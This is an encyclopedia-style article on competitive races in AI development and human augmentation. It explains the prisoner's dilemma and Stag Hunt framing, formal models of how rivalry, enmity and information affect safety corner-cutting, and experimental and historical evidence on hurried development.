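# Arms races and secrecy in AI and human augmentation, and the conflicts they could cause

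## What is an arms race in AI and human augmentation?

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up a capability because its rival does. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, journalists and researchers have also used the phrase for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments, mostly American or Chinese, compete to build the most capable systems. Some writers extend it to human augmentation, the use of drugs, implants, devices or genetic change to raise human abilities above their normal level. The fear in both fields is that people in a hurry will take less care and hide more of their work, which could lead to unrest within countries or war between them.

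### Arms races and races to a finish line

The phrase "arms race" dates from the 1850s, according to the encyclopedia.com entry *Arms Race*, but politicians and the public came to see arms races as a cause of war in their own right only after the First World War. *Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) defines an arms race as a competitive growth of armaments in peacetime by two states, or two coalitions, that have conflicting aims or fear each other. The growth must be a reaction to a rival, so a government that orders warships to create jobs is not in an arms race. The United States was not in one when it expanded its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, since no other power's actions seem to have prompted the expansion.

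Other scholars also require a numerical threshold. Michael Wallace, writing in 1979, reserved the term for abnormally fast growth in military spending, above 10% a year in real terms, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5%. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied that test to military AI and concluded that no arms race existed, because the US Department of Defense spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. That figure is too old to show whether an arms race exists in 2026. Scharre's other objection is less dated. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most of the money behind it is private and does not go into weapons. A definition that covers capabilities as well as armaments avoids this difficulty but is looser.

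A technology race is a competition to be first to a new technology, in which the winner takes most of the prize. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced AI and spaceflight as examples, and notes that people often call these contests arms races too. Unlike an arms race, a technology race has a finish line, such as the first landing on the Moon. The naval arms race between Britain and Germany had none, because each new battleship gave the other side a reason to order another. Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, object that the word "race" leads most readers to assume AI has a finish line without asking whether it does.

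Huntington's essay helps with that question because it distinguishes quantitative from qualitative races. In a quantitative race each side makes more of the weapons it already has, while in a qualitative race each side replaces its weapons with better ones. Huntington compared the quantitative race to a marathon, which the side with more resources and determination tends to win, and the qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. Governments ask "How much?" in a quantitative race and "How soon?" in a qualitative one. A qualitative race need not increase spending. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden warships. A spending test like Wallace's could therefore miss an intense qualitative race.

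Leads in the race for a particular technology are short. In May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction and Britain had seven; by 1866 Britain had nineteen and France thirteen. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a hydrogen weapon only ten months after. Competition in AI looks similar so far. *10张图，看懂中美AI较量*, a November 2026 post on the Caixin blog of the Chinese business writer 吴晓波 (Wu Xiaobo), says that the industry put China about two years behind the United States when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, some analysts put the gap at about four months. These are rough estimates that depend on which models and tests one compares.

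One serious reason to think AI might break the pattern is the hypothesis of an "intelligence explosion", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes. In this scenario, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster still. A small lead could then grow instead of shrinking, and the first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might hold a lasting advantage over everyone else. If the hypothesis is right, AI development is a technology race with a real finish line rather than another series of short races. The paper also cites analysts who expect espionage to wear away any lead, so the leading country would have to keep its results from leaking as well as make fast progress.

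### How two cautious rivals can both end up hurrying

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are each preparing to release a new model. Each can take care, which means finishing its safety tests, or hurry, which means skipping some. The best outcome for each developer is to hurry while the other takes care, because it then wins the race. The second best is for both to take care, and the third is for both to hurry. The worst is to take care while the other hurries, because the developer then loses the race and also has to live with its rival's rushed system. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each box.

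| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 1 by taking care and 2 by hurrying. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore hurry and get 2 each, in the bottom right box, although both would rather take care and get 3 each, in the top left. If only one developer switched to taking care, it would drop from 2 to 1. A set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

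The game is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The players did not always defect, although defecting every time is the equilibrium. When people expect to meet again, each can punish or reward the other's last move, which makes cooperation possible. This gives some hope for cooperation in a competition with many rounds, but much less in a race with a finish line, where the losers may not get another round.

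The table also assumes that developers prefer winning by haste to joint care. A developer that truly feared a disaster might rank joint care first. This gives a different game, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, takes from Rousseau and calls the Stag Hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table makes taking care the best reply to a careful rival, while hurrying remains the best reply to a hasty one. There are now two Nash equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. Good evidence that the rival is taking care is enough to make caution the sensible choice in the Stag Hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains by outrunning a careful rival. In that case somebody has to change the payoffs, for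 instance with a penalty for haste. Formal models of AI races quantify these choices.

Planners sometimes never consider restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, in which case Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

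States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Bars on a householder's windows threaten nobody, but Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and any navy large enough for that could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. The dilemma is most severe when a state believes it could not survive being caught at a disadvantage. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, and supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Anyone who believes the first superintelligence will dominate the world is in the supporters' position. Scharre considers the security dilemma a better description of military AI than "arms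 race". He quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if rivals handed decisions to machines that acted faster, even if the machines chose badly.

### Who competes in AI, and what caution costs them

The main American competitors are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, with Nvidia supplying most of the specialised chips. Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. The companies that build the most capable models at any given time are called frontier developers. Their motives are largely commercial. *AI and Arms Races*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, stresses that the leading companies are not building weapons and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success.

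Governments compete through companies and alongside them. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to make the American military an "AI-first" fighting force. The Chinese military buys much of its AI from young private companies. It is disputed whether the two governments are running the same race. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

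In December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. The United States also had more computing infrastructure, with about 52 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 compared with China's 28, according to International Energy Agency figures repeated in the Caixin post. AI systems had also taken on a crucial part of the engineering work of building AI, which Rendall and colleagues say is arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing cycle described above.

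In AI development, a safety precaution is anything that lowers the chance of harm but takes time, money or computing power. Developers test a model before release, for example to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They do alignment work, which means training the model to pursue the aims they intend and checking that it does. They spend on security to stop thieves from copying the model and to keep the model out of systems it should not touch. They can also hold back a finished model until the other work is done. All of these precautions reduce a developer's lead.

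Corner-cutting means spending less time or effort on safety than one would without a competitor. Developers can also skip safety tests for other reasons, as in one of Scharre's examples. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and the account mentions no rival aircraft. Skipped tests at an AI company are likewise weak evidence of a race unless one can say what the company would have done without a competitor, which nobody observes directly.

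### What human augmentation covers

Human augmentation is a looser collection of technologies, at very different stages of development. Modafinil is a drug that doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, a disorder of sudden sleepiness, and that some healthy students and soldiers take to stay alert. Exoskeletons, frames worn on the body that take part of the load when the wearer lifts something, are also on the market. Brain implants exist for patients. In January 2024 Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded, put one into a paralysed man, who could then move a computer cursor by thought. The implant restores a lost ability, though the same hardware might one day raise people above the normal level. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after changing a gene in their embryos in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to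 prison the following year. Editing an embryo to reliably make a child cleverer or stronger is still hypothetical, partly because so many genes each contribute a little to such traits.

AI and human augmentation are part of an arms race only where people or armies adopt them because others have. For example, a student is in a race if they take modafinil because the rest of the class does and grades are relative, but not if they take it because they are tired and want to pass an exam.

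### From competition to conflict

The argument that an arms race could end badly is that competition leads developers to cut corners, then to conceal what they have done or can do from the public and from rivals. Accidents, distrust and fear of the other side's progress could follow, leading to unrest at home or war abroad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues, in terms close to the prisoner's dilemma, that taking part in an AI race may serve each company or country in the short run and still leave everyone worse off. There is now some experimental work on whether competition leads developers to cut corners, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which put people into a simplified two-player race.

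Huntington pointed out that two governments can match each other's arms only if each knows roughly what the other has, so complete secrecy would stop an arms race from starting. Partial secrecy leaves them guessing, especially about AI, which is harder to count than soldiers. Armed services tend to guess high. In 1914 the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, and the French believed that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

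The steps also do not have to happen in order. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing to superintelligence: being overtaken by the rival, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI. Only the third depends mainly on neglected safety work. A government that believes its rival is about to pull ahead could start a preventive war, an attack made now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, even if neither side has skipped a test or run a secret project.

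## Why would a developer who wants safety still cut corners?

In the two-by-two game above, a developer could only take care or hurry. Real developers choose how much care to take and rarely know exactly how close their rivals are, and formal race models allow for both. In most of these models, no competitor prefers a disaster to a rival's success. Competitors still give up some safety because the benefit of a better chance of winning outweighs the added risk of disaster from each small cut.

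### The basic model

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the other teams' precautions don't change these probabilities.

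A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the loss from being beaten divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured from the value of winning, so it need not involve hatred. Suppose a company values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −1. Being beaten is then a loss of 1 and a disaster is a loss of 2, so e is 0.5. If the company comes to value a disaster at less than −1, e falls.

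The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with haste. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping its precautions, but if µ is 10, haste rarely changes the result.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then face the same choice, and in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s. Each wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

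Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because with probability s the AI works and the team gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is therefore εse/µ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. In those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, so the cost is ε/n. If the gain is larger than the cost, every team has a reason to cut further. They stop where the two are equal:

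se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). For example, with two teams (n = 2), e = 1 and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25%.

Both teams would be better off with complete safety. Each would still win half the time and the AI would always work, so each could expect 0.5 instead of 0.375. But if both were completely safe, either could cut its safety by a small amount ε, gaining ε/1.5 from a better chance of winning and losing only ε/2 from the risk that its AI fails. A developer can therefore want everyone to be careful and still have a reason to be slightly less careful than the others. More rivals make this worse. With five teams, each suffers the consequences of its own haste only one time in five, and safety falls to 0.3.

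### When developers know where they stand

Teams behave differently once each knows its own capability. A strong team expects to win, so its own haste is more likely to cause a disaster, and it takes more care. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, that is half its capability, so a team at 1.5 chooses 0.75 and a team at 0.5 chooses 0.25. The stronger team always wins. If µ is 1.5, the stronger of the two teams has an average capability of 1, so its average safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

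If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap ∆ between the best team and the second best matters. When the best team chooses a safety of s, the second can overtake it only by choosing a safety below s − ∆, so winning is worth at most s − ∆ to the second team. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = ∆/e, so at that level the second team no longer gains by undercutting, and the leader doesn't need to cut safety further. With two teams and µ = 1.5, the gap averages 0.5. If e is 1, the leader's safety averages slightly less than 0.5, and the risk is about 52%.

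Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the general formulas.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| All capabilities | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] to that |

Five sets of values show how the risk moves.

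| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | None known | Own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that ignorance is the safest condition in every row. This has little practical use, because a developer that tests its models learns roughly how capable they are, and preventing that would mean stopping the safety tests too. The useful comparison is between the last two columns, where developers know their own capability but only in one column know their rivals'.

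Whether openness is safer than private knowledge can depend on the level of enmity and on µ, which measures how much ability matters. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, openness is safer as long as µ is below about 1.67. With an enmity of 1 and µ = 3, openness doubles the risk. When knowledge is private, a reckless winner is likely only if all n teams are weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. When knowledge is public, two strong teams close in ability are enough, and that probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. As ability matters more, it therefore becomes more dangerous for close rivals to know that they are close.

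Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it under private knowledge if µ is large. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources to divide between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources towards speed, so adding firms again raises the risk. The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though each expects to lose, on balance, from reaching AGI.

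### How much a small lead matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), luck also plays a part. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

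1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance determines who wins. With a lead of 0.2, the leading state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Greater decisiveness usually means more danger, because a state gains little by skipping a test in a less decisive race, which luck will probably settle anyway. Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. If states learn that their capabilities are far apart, the laggard has little reason to gamble and the leader has room to be careful. If they learn that they are nearly level, both cut safety sharply to get in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect outweighs the added danger of close races at low and moderate decisiveness, so public knowledge is safer than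 private knowledge. The order reverses only in highly decisive races, at a decisiveness of m = 6 in their main simulation (with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44).

Even then, secrecy may reduce the risk very little. If m grows without limit in that simulation, the formulas in the table above give a risk of about 49.5% under both private and public knowledge. The argument for keeping capabilities secret from rivals therefore holds only if decisiveness and enmity are both high and abilities vary widely.

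Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with two Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States, believing it was behind, quickly built up its own force. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Accurate information might have slowed the build-up. Sputnik is their example of information speeding up a race. The public launch by a close rival led President Eisenhower to give new priority to an American satellite programme he had let drift. Both cases fit the model's account of who hurried and when. They are weaker evidence about safety, since the missile case in particular concerns the number of weapons built rather than precautions skipped.

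The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. Spending then rose steeply, to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. The scientists went ahead with the first test in 1945 although some still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, an early fear of the physicist Edward Teller that their calculations had shown to be improbable. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose along with decisiveness, and their effects cannot be separated in this case.

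In the model, competitors' choices depend on how decisive they believe the race to be. A developer convinced that a few weeks' lead will decide the race has a strong reason to cut corners, even if that lead would have disappeared within months. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the risk.

### When the losers can cause a disaster too

So far only the winner's precautions have counted, but AI companies in second or third place also train and release powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the winner determine a share γ of overall safety, between one half and all of it, while the loser determines the rest.

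This leads to free-riding. A state's precautions now partly benefit its rival by making the rival's victory safer, and a state with high enmity cares little about that benefit. When nobody knows any capability, equilibrium safety is multiplied by 1 − e(1 − γ). In the two-team example with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, safety falls from 0.75 to 0.375 if winner and loser matter equally, and the risk rises from 25% to 62.5%. Known capabilities create a further problem because the loser is usually the side that is less capable and has cut more corners.

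The effect is larger than any difference between public and private knowledge in the examples with µ = 1.5. A careful developer's lead also does less to make the race safer if the developers behind it can cause the same disaster, because the lead protects people only from what the winner might do.

### When regulation helps and when it hurts

The models above assume that developers work out their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well. Pairs of developers drawn from a population race each other over many steps. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff at every step and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe developer keeps its full payoff and moves at a higher speed v, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Some developers start safe and then copy the other player's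 last move.

How much the prize matters to developers depends on how far away it is. In the paper's main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each step brings in 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize averages 100 per step and outweighs everything else. If it takes a million steps, the average is only 0.01, and developers care mostly about their regular earnings.

Take the short race first. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish v times as fast, so over the same period each earns (1 − p)v/2. Joint safety is therefore better for the developers when

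p > 1 − 1/v.

That does not make safety spread. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing, while the unsafe one earns (1 − p)v. Safe behaviour wins out among imitators only if it earns more when its results against both kinds of opponent are added up, that is, if 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − p)(v + v/2). This requires

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe behaviour spreads and leaves developers better off on average. Above 78%, a setback is so likely that safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Between the two, unsafe behaviour takes over even though all the developers would do better if they were all safe. Han and colleagues argue that regulation raises welfare only in this middle zone. It changes nothing above 78%, and below 33% it does more harm than good.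 The middle zone grows when more than two developers compete, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the rest to the prize.

In the long race, safe behaviour usually dominates, and some developers are so careful that they reduce the developers' joint earnings. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should then monitor less and encourage risk-taking.

These thresholds are based on a definition of welfare as the developers' average earnings, which leaves out everybody else. A 30% chance of a setback counts as acceptable because the faster developers still earn slightly more on average (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, compared with 1). If a setback also harmed the public, regulation would become worthwhile at a lower level of risk, possibly a much lower one. The finding that rules can be wasteful is sound when the risk is small and falls only on developers, but it does not apply to disasters that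 harm other people.

The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* can also resemble the Stag Hunt. If each player must be either always safe or always unsafe, and the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%, then all-safe and all-unsafe play are both Nash equilibria.

### Why safer technology can lead to more risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that safety research does not always reduce the danger of a race. In their model, rival states decide whether to deploy a new technology at once or wait until they understand its risks better. When a powerful version becomes safer, each use is less likely to end badly, but more states are willing to use it, an effect economists call risk compensation.

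Partial progress in safety research can increase the actual risk if it makes a developer willing to release a stronger but more dangerous system. Suppose a developer can release a strong system with a 30% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance. It finds 30% too high, so it releases the weaker one. Safety researchers then halve the strong system's risk to 15%. The developer finds that acceptable and switches, which triples the actual risk from 5% to 15%. If the researchers had cut the strong system's risk to 3%, the switch would have made everyone safer.

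Risk compensation requires a developer that is holding back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the effect to cases in which competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. A respondent to the EA Forum post *notes on risk compensation* doubts that AI developers show this kind of restraint. If they already build the most capable system they can, safety work lowers the risk without prompting them to take more. This reasoning is sound, but it also implies that a developer that does hold back when it sees a danger might take more risks when the danger shrinks.

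In the same model, a closer race can be less dangerous. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it gambles on the technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues found that when rivals know each other's position, the risk rises as the gap narrows. In their model capability is fixed and everyone chooses once, so evenly matched rivals can compete only by cutting safety. States that can learn over time have a reason to wait, and a state that has caught up can compete without gambling.

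### What the models take for granted

All these models assume that safety slows development. If it didn't, every team would choose complete safety and competition would do no harm. Even partly reducing the slowdown can lower the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing it by a quarter has the same effect as raising µ by a third. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the risk falls from 25% to zero if neither team knows any capabilities, from 50% to 33% if each knows only its own, and from 52% to 42% if both know both. Some precautions probably pay for themselves, such as training that makes a model easier to sell because it follows instructions more reliably. Competition gives developers no reason to skip these precautions, and the models do not apply to them.

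Moving fast can be dangerous in itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they are all held to the same limit on the share of computing power used for capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Making every company use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, without slowing the race, only lowers the chance to about 54%. These results show how the parts of the model interact, but they aren't a forecast, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They do suggest that a developer could have a large safety budget and still cut corners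 by moving too fast.

The models also assume that there is one winner, or at least a large prize for coming first. If second place is nearly as good, enmity (e) is low and most of the danger disappears. In the private-knowledge case of Armstrong and colleagues, a risk of about 15% remains with two teams and µ = 1.5 even as e approaches zero, but only because the smallest lead decides the race. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where luck also affects who wins, states that do not care who wins choose full safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats the winner's advantage as variable, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

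Competition doesn't always speed up deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms release AI too early when the first mover gains most, but may release it too late when coming second is an advantage because each firm can wait and learn from a rival's experiments.

Companies in Gan's model hurry mainly because they want to win the contest for the prize and because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit. Removing it after the other cause closes less of the gap, and the average over both orders is 65%. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%. The prize therefore matters a great deal, but removing it would leave part of the problem.

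Openness can mean sharing information about how capable each company is, or sharing the capability itself. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, rivals learn how capable the others are. Learning that a rival is equally capable may prompt a company to speed up. Gan considers an idealised case in which every company publishes its capability findings at once, so its rivals gain the same capability. Since no company can then get ahead, they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Real releases fall short of this because companies publish late and keep some research private.

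Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues also have each competitor choose its level of safety only once. AI developers choose repeatedly and can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, pacing (limiting their speed so that safety can keep up) is an equilibrium, but racing unconditionally is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and the firms are again in a Stag Hunt.

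Fear of disaster can hold back even selfish firms, provided each can see when the other breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm can see its rival's new capability. In the middle range of risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The old finding that knowledge of rivals is harmful is therefore weakest for competitors who meet repeatedly and could restrain each other, which is the case that matters most for policy.

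The last assumption is that a disaster hurts every team equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 when one occurs. Suppose instead that a disaster ruins only the team that causes it, and that the losers get 1 − e whatever happens to the winner. If no capabilities are known, balancing gain against loss as before gives a safety of µ/n + 1 − e, up to the maximum of 1. With five teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1.5, the risk of disaster falls from 40% to 20%. A team now has more reason to let a rival take the risk, because the rival's failure no longer hurts it. At e = 1 nothing changes, because losing is then as bad as a disaster.

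When everyone would share the harm from a disaster, its size can also become irrelevant to a developer's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a winner-takes-all race in which the disaster lowers every player's payoff by the same amount. That loss cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting, so even an enormous disaster deters nobody. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a worse disaster lowers e and makes everyone more careful, because each team's own precautions affect whether it happens. The loss cancels out only for a developer that believes its rival would run the same risk anyway. A developer that thinks its own caution would change the odds has more reason to be careful when the disaster would be worse.

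## Do competing AI developers cut corners in practice?

Competition makes researchers hurry, and a large study of biologists gives good evidence that the hurried work is worse. The evidence about AI developers is weaker. Staff have complained of rushed tests, and two leading companies have included provisions about their rivals in their safety policies. But nobody can compare a frontier developer that has competitors with a similar one that has none.

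### A race between paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 players recruited online. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player. In every round, both simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Unsafe development also earned slightly more points in each round, earning 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

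Unsafe choices created the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only winners and players who tied faced this risk. It was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for a player who had been unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had been unsafe less often. In the 90% version, two players who were always safe could expect about 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect about 7 each.

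Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play. Instead, players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both versions, and their taste for risk made no measurable difference.

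The researchers ran the 10% version later, after the first results had differed from their model's predictions. Players in it were unsafe 64% of the time. This rate is hard to compare with the rate in the 60% version because the two versions ran on different dates and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

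The findings behind the paper's title came from looking through the data afterwards. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had done so. In one analysis, a player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after a safe move by the rival would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. Some of this may not be a reaction to the rival, because if some pairs were more reckless than others throughout, one player's unsafe moves would often follow the other's by coincidence. In a second analysis that allows for such differences, the link is much weaker and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

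The evidence that falling behind makes people choose unsafe moves is even weaker. Players who were behind were clearly more likely to make an unsafe move only when both players had been safe in the previous round, and that result was significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. Position in the race also depends on earlier choices, since unsafe moves cover more ground and the player who is behind has always made fewer of them.

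Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. A version in which people worked alone towards the same prize would have tested that. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, and the most anyone could lose was a few pounds. The experiment does show that many people will accept a large delayed risk to go faster, even when that risk rises from 60% to 90% and recklessness becomes far more costly to them. They may have misjudged the risk rather than weighed it against the prize.

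### Biologists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition makes the work worse.

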